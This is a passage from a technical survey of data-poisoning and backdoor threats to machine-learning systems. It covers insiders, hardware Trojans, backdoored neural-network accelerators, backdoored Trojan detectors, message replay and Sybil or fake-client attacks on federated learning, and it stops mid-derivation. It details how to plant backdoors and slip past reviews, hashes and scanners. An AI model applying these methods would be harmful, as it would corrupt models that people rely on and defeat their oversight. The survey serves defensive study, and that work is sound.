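Checking every record this way also takes time and exposes private data. The fleet would need one prompt for each of its 100,000 windows, and each prompt sends data from part of a person's day to an outside company. If each transmission has a small independent chance *a* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in *m* transmissions is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ. At one in a million per prompt, the chance is about 10% for the whole fleet. Mithsara and colleagues suggest running smaller models on the edge node, which would keep the data local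 but put the checker on the same machine as the labeler.

Even a perfect checker of this kind would accept false readings if their label fits. If a hijacked watch sends fake readings that look like a fall and an uncompromised edge node labels them "fall", the model won't flag them because the label matches the readings.

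## Insiders with access to data and training systems

Insiders are people with legitimate access to the data, the labelling, the training system or the design of the devices. For example, whoever administers the computer that runs a label check may be able to exempt certain records or switch the check off. Chip and device designers act before any data exist. People who work for the cloud trainer can corrupt data that thousands of uncompromised devices have already supplied.

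### What legitimate access adds

A data engineer who can write to the cloud database can change all 100,000 records in the example fleet, while one edge node labels only a quarter of them. The detector stops reporting falls for anyone once half of all falls are labeled "no fall". If a tenth of the records are falls, the engineer can cause this by changing 5,000 labels, and can spread the changes so that no wearer or node stands out.

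Insiders may also know how the cloud trainer looks for bad data. Suppose that reviewers inspect 300 random records and that 1% of all records have false labels. The chance that the reviewers see at least one false label is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

An insider who knows which records the reviewers will sample can alter only the others, leaving the review no chance of finding a changed record. Insiders can also undermine defences that rely on trusted data. FedMADE evaluates every client's model on just ten trusted examples of each class, so someone who can edit those examples can change how much weight each client receives.

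Some insiders can corrupt the training data without touching the database. Before training, software cuts the stored readings into windows and matches each window with its label. An engineer could change this preprocessing code to shift every label four seconds later, so that "fall" would describe the stillness after the fall. The stored readings and labels would still be correct, so an inspection of the database would find nothing. If a colleague noticed the fault in the code, it would look like an ordinary bug.

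Administrators may also be able to destroy evidence of an attack by deleting log entries and overwriting backups, whereas someone who hijacks a wearable leaves traces on servers that belong to others.

Federated learning keeps the raw records away from the cloud trainer's staff, but whoever runs the aggregator can still choose which clients take part, set their weights or replace the averaged parameters.

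### Staff, contractors and stolen accounts

Job titles vary, but the main roles usually come with different powers.

| Role | What the person can usually change | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Stored records, filters and preprocessing code | May not control the final test |
| Annotation manager | Labelling instructions, choice of annotators, decisions on disputed labels | Cannot change the readings |
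| Model engineer | Training code, settings and the finished model | May see only processed data |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract covers, often labels or part of the code | Access should end with the contract |
| Outsider with a stolen staff account | Whatever the account's owner can change | Has to learn the system, and the owner may notice |

An annotation manager can poison training data through the labeling instructions alone. If the instructions say that a slow slide from a chair does not count as a fall, honest annotators will label those falls wrongly. Because the annotators will agree with one another, a check for disagreement between them will not detect the error.

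Contract annotators would see only the records assigned to them, so a group of them has less power than one would expect from their numbers. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) argues that 3% to 5% of annotators acting together could significantly change a model's behaviour. It cites Jha and colleagues' label-only backdoor as support, but the attacker in that work could usually choose from the whole training set.

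Hershkovitz also counts intruders inside an organisation as insiders. An intruder with a stolen password has the same permissions as the employee, but they require different defences. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, may stop the intruder but not the employee, who has the phone. Hershkovitz includes AI agents too, because companies now give some of them continuous access to internal data. An attacker who took over such an agent could quietly filter or alter the data it collects.

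### A taxonomy of insider attacks

Aloraini, Javed and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial machine learning in IoT from an insider point of view*, reviewed attacks on machine learning in the Internet of Things, meaning networks of connected sensors and devices. Their taxonomy takes a system one stage at a time. For each stage inside the organisation that interacts with the model, it sets out:

- whether the insider can read or write the training data;
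- how much the insider knows about the model and the features, which are the values the model computes from raw readings;
- whether the insider can alter the raw readings or only the features;
- whether the insider can observe the model's answers.

The analyst works out from the insider's powers which attacks are possible, what they could achieve, and whether they would affect chosen inputs or the model in general.

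The method is useful, but Aloraini and colleagues selected the attacks by what the attacker knows, not by whether the attacker works for the target organization. They treated a paper as describing an insider threat if the attacker had full or partial knowledge of the target. An outsider who had learned about a model from what its developers published would therefore count as an insider, but not an annotator who can write labels into the training set and knows nothing about the model.

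Two of the attack methods in the review corrupt training, and ten mislead a finished model. One of the training methods is label flipping. The other, gradient ascent, searches for a single harmful training example. If θ(*x*) is the model that results from training with the example *x* included, and *L* is that model's error on other data, the attacker repeatedly adjusts *x* in the direction that raises the error:

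$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x L\big(\theta(x)\big).$$

The attacker needs the training data, or similar data as a substitute, to calculate θ(*x*), but does not necessarily need an employee's access.

None of the five published applications in the review requires insider access to data or training systems. Only one affects training. In that case, a regulator puts sensors around factories to measure emissions, and a polluting factory tampers with the readings from its own site. The factory has no access to the regulator's database, and in an edge-to-cloud system this is an attack on end devices or their surroundings. The other four are evasion attacks. In one, the attacker has the password to a home network, which a stranger could also obtain. In the other three, the attacker knows the medical or malware-detection model in detail.

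Aloraini and colleagues also analyze two systems of their own that include insider roles. In the "chatty factory", products send data about their use back to the manufacturer, where people and software label the data together. An annotator can alter both raw readings and features but may know nothing about the model, while a model engineer knows the model but usually receives only the features. Nobody tested attacks from either position.

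The other system is a face-recognition door lock, for which employees submit their own photographs. A dishonest employee could submit a poisoned photograph that works as a backdoor. This person works for the organisation but contributes only one record, much like a wearer in SmartFall. Aloraini and colleagues say the employee knows nothing about the features or the model, which contradicts their assumption that an insider has at least partial knowledge.

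### What IBM's testers could reach

X-Force Red is an IBM team that companies hire to attack their systems. *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, describes seven types of attack that the team has carried out on clients' training systems. Each requires valid credentials. The testers found some on file shares, on a data scientist's computer or in public code repositories, and obtained others by phishing. The attacks therefore start from outside, but they show what someone with a valid account can do.

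The components gave different kinds of access:

- **Code repositories** held the programs that training jobs run. Many companies' systems fetch the latest version automatically, so a change to the code ran on the training computers without any further action by the testers.
- **Notebooks**, the documents in which data scientists write and run code, sometimes contained passwords for other systems.
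- **Training computers** often held credentials for model servers and company data stores, and sometimes held training data.
- **Model storage** contained the trained models. With write access, the testers could replace a model file.

On one cloud platform, a user with read-only access to the machine-learning service could still replace a model if they had write access to the underlying storage. A company that reviews permissions only in the machine-learning service would therefore miss some of the people who can change its models.

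Hawkins calls replacing model files "model poisoning", but the new files contained commands that ran when a computer loaded them. The testers took control of the computer but did not change what a model had learned or poison training data. Someone with the same access to the code or the data stores could probably poison the data, since altering records takes no more permission than altering code.

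Hawkins recommends treating people who work on training systems like database administrators, with separate accounts for that work, a second login step and access tokens that expire. The published detection rules flag an account that lists the available models, downloads one and then uploads a replacement. These rules should work well against a stolen account that normally does none of those things, but less well against a model engineer, who may do all of them in a normal week.

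### Documented sabotage

The best-known case of sabotage by an insider at an AI developer happened at ByteDance. *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* (Lv) reports the company's statement of 19 October 2024 that an intern had interfered with a model's training. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August but confirmed this publicly only after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024). According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the company said its online operations and other commercial projects were unaffected.

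ByteDance sued the intern in a Beijing court. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared out resources. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes a US$1.1 million claim against an intern as unusual. There seems to be no public report of a ruling. Rumours put the damage at more than 8,000 graphics processors and tens of millions of dollars, but ByteDance called those figures exaggerated, according to the South China Morning Post.

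The company's account establishes that someone disrupted training jobs, and the lawsuit alleges that the person did so by altering code. None of these reports mentions altered training data, so this is not a known case of data poisoning. It does show that a junior person could get enough access to a training system to disrupt it.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 are further from poisoning. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) describes an engineer in Beijing who deleted models and training data to free server space for personal use. A court imprisoned the engineer and ordered compensation. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details may be inaccurate. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a US jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing AI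 trade secrets, which involved copying information but not altering it.

Two other cases involve people who had lost their jobs, though neither concerns machine learning. CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026) covers the deletion of US federal databases after a hosting company dismissed twin brothers. A jury convicted one of them in May 2026. A Beijing legal casebook, 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, describes an IT engineer laid off in July 2022. Ten months later the engineer's administrator password still worked, and the engineer logged in from home by phone, changed the password and deleted data and operation logs. Restoring the data cost the company more than 120,000 yuan, and the court imposed a suspended prison sentence.

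None of this material contains a confirmed case of an insider poisoning training data, and Hershkovitz's four main examples of poisoning do not involve insiders. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a few thousand false labels may look like poor annotation for years, whereas the company in the casebook noticed its missing files the next morning. A company that does find false labels can also dismiss the person responsible quietly, and ByteDance's dismissal might have stayed private without the rumours.

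### Controls and the insiders who can defeat them

Some of this damage is easy to prevent. Closing the engineer's account in July 2022 would have stopped the attack in the casebook. A current employee needs an account, so the cloud trainer has to limit what one person can do with it.

**Separated duties** divide the work so that nobody controls the data, the training and the test at once. OWASP's security guidance, *Development-time threats*, recommends separate areas for preparing data and training models, with access only for those who need it. The training area can then run its own checks on data from the preparation area. This separation keeps a data engineer out of the training area, but the engineer can still poison the data because the job involves changing it. It does not protect against an administrator who can grant permissions in every area. Small teams may also have too few people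 to divide the work.

**Second-person approval** requires a colleague to accept a change before it takes effect. It suits code, where a reviewer can read the altered lines, and might have exposed the tampering alleged at ByteDance. A change to 5,000 labels is much harder to read. A reviewer who compares the totals before and after would notice if the number of falls had dropped from 10,000 to 5,000, but not if an insider had relabelled 2,500 falls as "no fall" and 2,500 other movements as "fall", because the totals would stay the same. The reviewer therefore needs to see a random sample of the changed records with their readings or video. Two people working together can defeat the control, and so can anyone who can bypass the approval system and write directly to the storage.

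**Append-only logs** let people add entries but not alter or remove them. The logging software can make tampering visible by chaining hashes, as remote attestation does, so that each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log can recalculate all of these hashes, so the cloud trainer should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside that administrator's control. The log still cannot show whether a change was honest. If an annotation manager issues bad instructions under their own name, the log will accurately record what looks like a normal decision.

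OWASP also suggests storing hashes of the data itself and checking them regularly. This reveals changes made to a record after its hash was stored, but not a record that was false when it arrived or preprocessing code that shifts the labels after the check.

**A test set held by others** prevents the people who train the model from adjusting it to the test or editing the answers. It works well against general damage, such as a detector that misses half of all falls, but a narrow attack can disappear in the ordinary variation of the results. Suppose that the test contains 400 falls, four from each wearer in the fleet, and the detector normally catches 93%. The standard error, a measure of how much that figure varies by chance, is

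$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{400}} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 percentage points. A detector that misses every fall by one particular wearer loses only about 0.9 points. Reporting results for each wearer would help, although four falls per person is very few. As OWASP points out, such a test will normally miss a backdoor too. And whoever holds the test set is an insider too, who could leak it or change its labels.

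OWASP's most demanding suggestion is to train several models in separately protected environments and ignore any whose output deviates from the rest. An insider would then have to reach most of the environments to control the result. The data has to be separate too, because if every environment copies its records from the same database, one data engineer can poison all the models in the same way and none will deviate.

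## Trojans built into devices

Chip designers and manufacturers can build a device so that it corrupts its own data. One way is to add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a circuit. Most Trojans have a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage when that condition occurs. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) notes that each part can be as small as one logic gate.

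A simple payload is an XOR gate on a signal wire. If the normal signal is *s* and the trigger's output is *t*, the wire carries

$$s_{\text{out}} = s \oplus t.$$

The gate passes the signal unchanged when *t* is 0 and inverts it when *t* is 1. If the trigger needs *k* bits in the circuit to have particular values at once, a random test activates it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A billion random tests would have a 21% chance of activating a 32-bit trigger, but only one chance in 18 billion of activating a 64-bit one.

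### Where a Trojan can enter

Few companies make a chip alone. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the growing threat of hardware Trojans to the industry's reliance on purchased circuit designs, design tools and outside design facilities. Attackers can also insert Trojans through foundries, assemblers and firmware suppliers.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could do | What a tester could compare it with |
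|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased circuit design | The vendor and its staff | Hide extra logic in the design | Often nothing, as the buyer never had a clean version |
| In-house design | Chip designers and contractors | Add logic or choose unsuitable components | An independent reference design |
| Design tools | The tool's vendor, or someone who has tampered with the tool | Alter the circuit while converting it into a layout | The output of a different tool |
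| Fabrication | Foundry staff, or someone who intercepts the design files | Swap logic gates in the layout | The original layout |
| Assembly and repair | Board assemblers and repair workshops | Replace a part, add a resistor or lengthen a wire | A trusted board |
| Factory firmware | Programmers, code suppliers and whoever loads the firmware | Alter readings in software | Source code that someone else has reviewed |

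Vendors may encrypt the designs they sell, which keeps the buyer from inspecting them but may not keep attackers out. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evil from Within* that a common encryption standard for circuit designs has known weaknesses, so a third party could decrypt a design, alter it and encrypt it again.

A Trojan can be added during fabrication even if the foundry itself is not corrupt. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) says that one employee with access to the layout files could swap a few gates, and the normal production process would then build the altered design into the chip. An assembler has less control over the chip but acts later, usually after the sensor has passed the factory's hardware checks.

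A firmware backdoor is malicious code rather than a malicious circuit, but it can reach the user in the same way. Secure boot and attestation do not protect against it if the manufacturer has approved the malicious version.

### Trojans that falsify readings

To poison training data, a Trojan has to be somewhere on the path from the sensor to the stored record. *SenTrojan* provides direct evidence that it can be in the sensor itself. The paper tested Trojans in 14 sensors, including microphones, accelerometers and thermometers, using sound, ultrasound, light or radio waves as triggers. In 50 trials per sensor, the trigger worked 82% to 100% of the time. Without the trigger, no Trojan activated, and the readings differed from a clean sensor's by less than 3% on average.

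The accelerometer version needs only one extra component. A resistor in the amplifier's power supply lowers the highest voltage the amplifier can produce, from *V*max to *V*′max. This makes no difference to ordinary movements, which stay below both limits. A loud tone at the sensor's resonant frequency, however, swings the output rapidly between its lowest and highest voltages. The average output then shifts by up to

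$$\frac{V_{\min} + V'_{\max}}{2} - \frac{V_{\min} + V_{\max}}{2} = -\frac{V_{\max} - V'_{\max}}{2}.$$

If the resistor lowers the upper limit from 5 volts to 4, the largest shift is half a volt. A filter after the amplifier removes the tone but lets the shift through, so the device records the shift as a real change in angle. The measured error reached 159° in one accelerometer model and 26° in another. Clean sensors exposed to the same tones gave correct readings.

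In a thermometer, the team changed no components and only lengthened the wires to the sensing element from 1 cm to 10 cm. Longer wires pick up radio waves better at some frequencies. A radio signal could shift the reading by between −2.2°C and +5.6°C with the short wires, and by between −11.6°C and +27.1°C with the long ones. An inspector who found the long wires would probably blame careless assembly.

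Larger Trojans, with 11 to 15 small components, can hold the sensor's output at a false value after the signal stops, until someone resets the circuit. They trigger only at a certain signal frequency or strength, and some also require the signal to last about four seconds, longer than a brief factory test. The cloud trainer can easily spot a fixed value. The accelerometer's false angles look more plausible, but they last only as long as the tone.

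The team did not train a model on the false readings, so it is an inference that such readings could poison a model. The inference is small, because Ino and colleagues have already shown that a fault detector can learn from readings of vibration that never happened. In a fall detector, a large angle error could make someone who is standing appear to be lying down. If an annotator watching a video correctly labels that window "standing", the result is clean-label poisoning.

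The case that factory firmware can poison training data still rests on analogy. *Intrusion Detection Systems-Enabled Power Electronics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) describes how malicious firmware or a hardware Trojan in a drone's flight computer could alter sensor data or motor commands. It proposes detectors for such changes but reports no measurements, and the data it discusses are used to steer a drone, not to train a model. Malicious firmware with the same access could falsify the records that a wearable uploads. If it were installed at the factory, it would also violate DÏoT's assumption that devices are uncompromised when they leave the factory.

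### Trojans in the chip that runs the model

A different kind of Trojan sits in an accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks quickly, and changes a model's answers without altering the training data. Clements and Lao (2018) were among the first to propose one, in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*.

Warnecke and colleagues put a Trojan in a commercial accelerator design, the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, and ran it on a ZCU104 development board. The board's chip is reprogrammable, so they could change the circuit without manufacturing a new chip. The Trojan was meant to make a traffic-sign classifier read a stop sign as "right of way" whenever a square pattern covered 6.25% of the image.

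Whoever designs an accelerator usually does not know which models it will run, so the Trojan has to be programmable. The attack has four steps:

1. Before manufacture, the attacker adds a circuit that can replace model parameters as the accelerator loads them.
2. After the device is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of its model and works out a backdoor that changes very few parameters.
3. The attacker loads the changed values into the Trojan, for example through an update or during a car's inspection.
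4. When the accelerator fetches parameters from certain memory addresses, the Trojan substitutes the changed values.

To find the changes δ to the model's parameters θ, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{x \in F} \Big[ \ell\big(f_{\theta+\delta}(x),\, y_s\big) + \ell\big(f_{\theta+\delta}(x + T),\, y_t\big) \Big] + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_1 .$$

*F* is a set of stop-sign photos and *T* is the trigger pattern. The first error term ℓ is small when the model still classifies a plain stop sign as a stop sign (*yₛ*), and the second is small when it classifies a sign with the pattern as "right of way" (*yₜ*). The last term penalises the total size of the changes. Warnecke and colleagues used 30 photos they took themselves, so the attacker needs no access to the training data.

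In one test, penalising the total size of the parameter changes produced seven changes and left the other parameters' rounded 8-bit values alone. Penalising the number of changes produced only two, but they were so large that they altered the scale used for rounding, and 43,739 of the rounded values changed. The Trojan has no room for that many.

The backdoor needed more changes on the accelerator itself. With 30 altered parameters, it worked on 78.15% of images with the trigger, and the rate levelled off at 83% after about 40 alterations. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed around 94%, the same as for the clean model after rounding. The accelerator's circuit grew by 0.24% and ran no slower. Warnecke and colleagues put the 30 parameters at 0.069% of the total, but that percentage matches the network's final layer, which has about 44,000 parameters, and the share of the whole network is far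 smaller.

Checking the data or the model file cannot reveal this attack because both are clean, and the altered values exist only inside the accelerator. The file's hash and signature are correct, and a backdoor scan will find nothing. A tester could run the same images on the accelerator and in ordinary software and compare the answers, but would be unlikely to see a clear difference without images that contain the trigger. Shuffling the parameters before sending them to the accelerator would stop the Trojan from changing the intended ones, but would not reveal the Trojan.

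*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo et al., 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The attack alters the model so that up to three neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger. One circuit on the chip detects that response, and a second changes the model's final scores. The attack succeeded every time on three standard image datasets and added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. On a clean chip, the altered model gives the right answer even when the trigger is present, so backdoor scanners don't flag it. However, the altered model's file differs from the original, so an owner who trained the model and kept a hash could detect the change if the file were still accessible.

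A Trojan in the accelerator can still lead to data poisoning if the model's outputs are used as training labels. Suppose an edge node uses an accelerator to label movement data for the cloud. If the Trojan makes the model label some falls "sitting", those wrong labels enter the training set even though the readings, the labelling program and the model file are all intact. None of these experiments tests an accelerator Trojan in combination with this kind of labelling.

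### Searching a design for Trojans

A buyer who has a circuit's netlist, the list of its gates and the wires between them, can look for a Trojan before anyone makes the chip. *HTDet* (2019) groups the wires by how they behave and flags the suspicious ones. In ten test circuits, it found between 61% and 100% of the Trojans' wires and correctly passed 99% of the clean ones. With 100,000 clean wires, a 1% error rate means 1,000 false alarms to check by hand.

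Machine learning can automate more of this search, but someone can then attack the detector's training. *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* (Pan and Mishra, 2022) considers a company that outsources this training to a cloud service. The service trains an ordinary detector on features such as the number of gates and loops on the input side of each suspicious region. It then trains a second, hidden network to recognise a signature on the output side. Small changes to the circuit, involving fewer than 25 gates, create this signature without changing the circuit's function. For example, two inverters in a row would cancel out.

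The service then merges the two networks. In simplified form, if *M*(*x*) is the ordinary detector's score for a circuit *x*, and *h*(*x*) is 1 when the signature is present and 0 otherwise, the merged detector gives

$$M^*(x) = M(x) - \lambda\, h(x)\, M(x).$$

The score changes sign when the signature is present and λ is above 1, and a circuit with a Trojan can then pass as clean. The score does not change without the signature.

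Pan and Mishra used 50 benchmark circuits. The ordinary detector was 98.5% accurate. The attack reached a 100% success rate with 6 to 21 changes to a circuit, depending on the type of hidden network. With the smallest network, the success rate was unstable and sometimes fell by about ten percentage points after reaching 100%. The attack also defeated STRIP, a method for detecting inputs that carry a trigger.

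This attack requires much more control than adding false records to someone else's data. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the signature, and the attacker also added a network to the finished detector. A company that trains its own detector would not be exposed to this form of the attack, although it could still receive poisoned examples from outside. The attacker would also need access to the circuit design to put a Trojan into a chip.

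### Inspecting and measuring finished chips

An inspector who has a chip's original layout can compare it with the finished chip to look for planted changes. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) did this with a scanning electron microscope for chips from four manufacturing generations. According to Electronics For You, they found every planted change in the 90, 65 and 40 nanometre chips. There were about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells (small ready-made circuits that perform logic operations), few enough for a person to check. The researchers missed some of the changes in the 28 nanometre chip, which was harder to inspect because a speck of dirt could hide a whole row of cells.

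Dorschel and colleagues found that better images often would not solve the problem. They compared cells by their vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots in the images. If 12 of the 16 vias in two cells line up, the cells have a similarity of 0.75. In the 28 nanometre library of cells, five pairs with different functions had a similarity of 1. The 90 and 40 nanometre libraries had one such pair each. Many of the most similar pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it.

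Dorschel and colleagues' method found every change that Puschner and colleagues had planted, and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But some changes are harder to see, and the method missed nearly every swap between the two most similar cells in the 90 nanometre library. Dorschel and colleagues also showed that such swaps can disable a processor's security. In one design, replacing two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, switched off the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered processors, and electrical tests might have caught the change.

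A designer can leave the lookalike cells out of a chip without making it much larger or slower. This helps against a dishonest foundry but not a dishonest designer, whose layout would already contain the Trojan.

Microscope inspection usually destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample. One chip may be enough if the Trojan is in the layout, because then every chip has it. If an assembler has altered only a fraction *f* of the devices, the probability that a sample of *n* includes none of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At *f* = 0.01, a buyer who takes 20 devices apart has an 82% chance of finding no altered device.

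Electrical measurement leaves the chip intact. The tester measures its power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions and looks for signs of extra circuitry. As Liu and colleagues explain, ordinary differences between chips make a small Trojan hard to see. Suppose that power use varies from chip to chip by a standard deviation σ of 2%, and that a Trojan adds δ = 0.24%. To make the average difference between a suspect group and a clean group three times its standard error, each group needs

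$$n = 18 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = 1{,}250$$

chips. For the 0.01% that Amgain and colleagues report, it would take 720,000. Even these numbers are optimistic, because two production batches can differ by more than 0.24% without any Trojan. Amgain and colleagues call their Trojan undetectable for this kind of reason, but they did not run any hardware tests.

Sensor Trojans may be easier to detect by measurement. In *SenTrojan*, the two altered accelerometers differed from clean ones by about 16% in power use under the same conditions. The paper compares this difference with the normal variation in a sensor's power use as its surroundings change, but a tester can hold the surroundings constant. Measuring electrical impedance could also expose the larger Trojans, though a longer wire might escape notice. Testers could also try to set off a Trojan with a wide range of sounds, lights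 and radio frequencies. This works less well if the trigger has to last several seconds or follow a pattern, because there are too many combinations to try.

Most of these measurements need a trusted chip for comparison, and one may not exist. If a foundry added the Trojan, the designer still has the correct layout and may be able to have a clean chip made elsewhere. If the Trojan was in a purchased design, every chip made from that design contains it, so comparing the chips with one another won't reveal it. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) still lists low reliability in detecting small Trojans among the problems with current methods.

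### One component in every device

A foundry makes thousands of chips from one layout, so a single change to the layout can affect a whole product line. If all 100 wearables in the example fleet contain the same altered accelerometer, the Trojan could change every record. The same part may also be in other companies' products.

The actual poison fraction can be much lower. With a trigger like those in *SenTrojan*, the attacker has to send a signal to each device, and the reported distances were between 20 cm and about 5 m. An attacker who can get close to only one wearer poisons at most 1% of the fleet's records. A built-in timer would avoid this limit because it could affect every device at once. Amgain and colleagues suggest that a hardware Trojan could stay inactive for months before it starts to work.

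If every accelerometer has the same constant error, such as reading 5% too high, the model may still work normally because its training data and later inputs are both off by the same amount. Problems would start if the manufacturer switched to accelerometers without the error. An attacker who wants the detector to miss falls therefore needs an error that appears only under certain conditions, such as during a hard impact.

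Adding a second accelerometer of the same model would not help, because it would have the same Trojan. An accelerometer from a different supplier might not have it, and buying half of the fleet's accelerometers from another supplier would also halve the number of records the Trojan could affect. However, a small manufacturer with two suppliers would have to test and calibrate two versions of the product.

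Nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. If the manufacturer knows exactly what the Trojan does, new firmware may be able to work around it, for instance by switching off the affected sensor. The firmware cannot recover movements that the sensor failed to record correctly. The cloud trainer can delete the bad records and retrain, but the devices will keep producing more until someone replaces them. Malicious firmware is easier to remove, provided the people who write the update did not add the backdoor.

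Retraining does not remove a Trojan from an accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues retrained their traffic-sign models for 20 rounds and found that the same parameter changes still produced a working backdoor most of the time. They also point out that an attacker could put the Trojan in every car but load the backdoor into only a few. A tester who picked a car at random would then probably get one that contained the Trojan but behaved normally.

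## Outsiders who inject data

Someone with no role in a system and no control over its genuine devices can still get false data into the training set. An outsider can alter or repeat messages on their way to the cloud, enrol fake devices, or send false reports through a channel that accepts data from anyone.

### Altering and replaying messages

Many sensors send their readings over MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. Marche, Massidda and colleagues point out in *Secure and Trusted Crowdsensing for Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2025) that MQTT does not encrypt messages by default, so someone on the network path can read and change them.

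An attacker may not need to understand a message to replay it. Mosenia (2017), in *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things*, attacked home and industrial monitoring systems by replaying recorded sensor messages and by forging new ones. A door sensor in the home system kept sending the same static packet, so a recording worked as well as the original. The attacks were meant to trigger false emergency responses, but a model trained on the stored messages would also learn from the false ones.

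Encryption hides a message but does not always prevent changes to it. Some methods combine the message *m* bit by bit with a secret sequence *s*, giving *c* = *m* ⊕ *s*. If an attacker flips bits of *c* in a pattern *d*, the receiver decrypts

$$(c \oplus d) \oplus s = m \oplus d.$$

An attacker who knew which bit held the label could turn "fall" into "no fall" without reading anything else. Modern protocols such as TLS, which secures web traffic, therefore also authenticate each message. For a reading *x*, a device could send the code

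$$t = \text{MAC}_k(\text{id} \,\Vert\, n \,\Vert\, x),$$

where *k* is a secret key, id is the device's identity and *n* is a counter that rises with every message. The edge node recomputes *t* and rejects the message if the two codes differ, which exposes any alteration. It also rejects any message whose counter is not higher than the last one, which stops replays. The device must remember its counter when the battery runs flat, or old messages may become acceptable again.

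Replayed records can do harm even if every one is true. SmartFall's recall fell when its training data held too many windows of everyday activity, and an attacker could shift the mix in the same direction by replaying such windows. The effect might differ, because copies of a few windows vary less than data from ordinary wear. The cloud trainer can also delete exact duplicates.

In an ordinary web connection, only the server proves its identity. Mutual authentication requires the device to prove its identity too, with its own key. Strangers then cannot pose as a wearable, and a wearable will not send its data to a fake gateway.

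These checks cannot guarantee that a message arrives. Villa and Casilari's wrist detector transmits only after a strong movement, so an attacker could remove possible falls from the data by jamming its radio link whenever it transmits, without decrypting anything. A gap in the counter would show that messages were lost but not whether jamming was the cause, because poor reception leaves the same gap.

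An attacker who has the device's key passes all of these checks, and the attacker may be the device's owner. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, demonstrated this on Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. The app encrypted its messages to protect them in transit, but the team controlled the phone and made it trust their own relay, which let them read the app's commands. They then wrote a small program that sent the same commands with invented positions. Building the server's certificate into the app makes the messages harder to intercept, but a phone's owner can alter the app as well.

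### Why cheap identities defeat a majority

One ordinary server ran 1,000 of these virtual cars with 2% of its processor and 11% of its memory. Another script registered 1,000 accounts in a day. A Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many participants, is therefore much easier than hijacking the same number of real devices.

Majority voting and the median rely on each vote coming from a different party. With *n* honest participants and *m* fake ones that all send the same value, the attacker controls the median as soon as *m* exceeds *n*. If ten honest devices each propose a change of +0.1 to a parameter and eleven fake ones propose −10.9, the median is −10.9. Clipping every update to a length of 0.2 slows the attack, but the attacker still controls the median, which is now −0.2, and can lower the parameter by 1.0 in five rounds.

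In the example fleet, 101 fake wearables would outvote the 100 real ones. If the fleet's app accepted new accounts as easily as Waze did, a script could register the fake ones in about two and a half hours.

A defence against one dishonest participant can help an attacker who has many. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) examines a detector that learns which programs normally start which others. Each of 247 computers reported a day's counts of these launches, and an aggregator added them up. The attacker controlled one computer and wanted a suspicious pair of programs to look more normal. Adding 9,047 invented events, 0.04% of the total, lowered the pair's anomaly rating from 50 to 30.

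The counts were very uneven, and one computer supplied a quarter of them. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest having each client report shares instead of counts, so that all clients have equal weight. That stops one client from dominating, but it also gives every fake client as much weight as a real computer. They therefore also recommend strong authentication, but note that some systems cannot use it because participants must stay anonymous. They also suggest comparing each client's reports with its earlier ones, which would do little against a fake client that lied from the start.

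### Fake clients in federated learning

A fake client needs no sensor and no training data if the system uses federated learning, because it can send an invented model update. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, tested this form of model poisoning. The attacker chooses a bad model with parameters *w′*, for example one with random values. In every round, each fake client receives the current model *wᵗ* and sends the update

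$$g = \lambda\,(w' - w^t),$$

which points from the current model to the bad one. The factor λ was a million. The attacker does not need to know anyone's data or which aggregation rule the server uses. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) ranks this as the simplest attack of its kind, requiring the least knowledge and ability.

The experiments had 1,000 genuine clients. With ordinary averaging, adding ten fake clients reduced the model to random guessing. The trimmed mean was more resistant, but on a set of shopping records, 100 fake clients (9.1% of all clients) still reduced accuracy by 32%, and 250 reduced it by 49%. Fake clients that sent random noise instead reduced accuracy by at most 4%.

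It may seem odd that a minority could do this, since the server knew the number of fake clients and dropped that many values from each end. The trimming itself introduces an error. If all 100 fake values for a parameter lie below the honest ones, the server drops them, but it also drops the 100 highest honest values. Suppose the honest values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average of those that remain is off by

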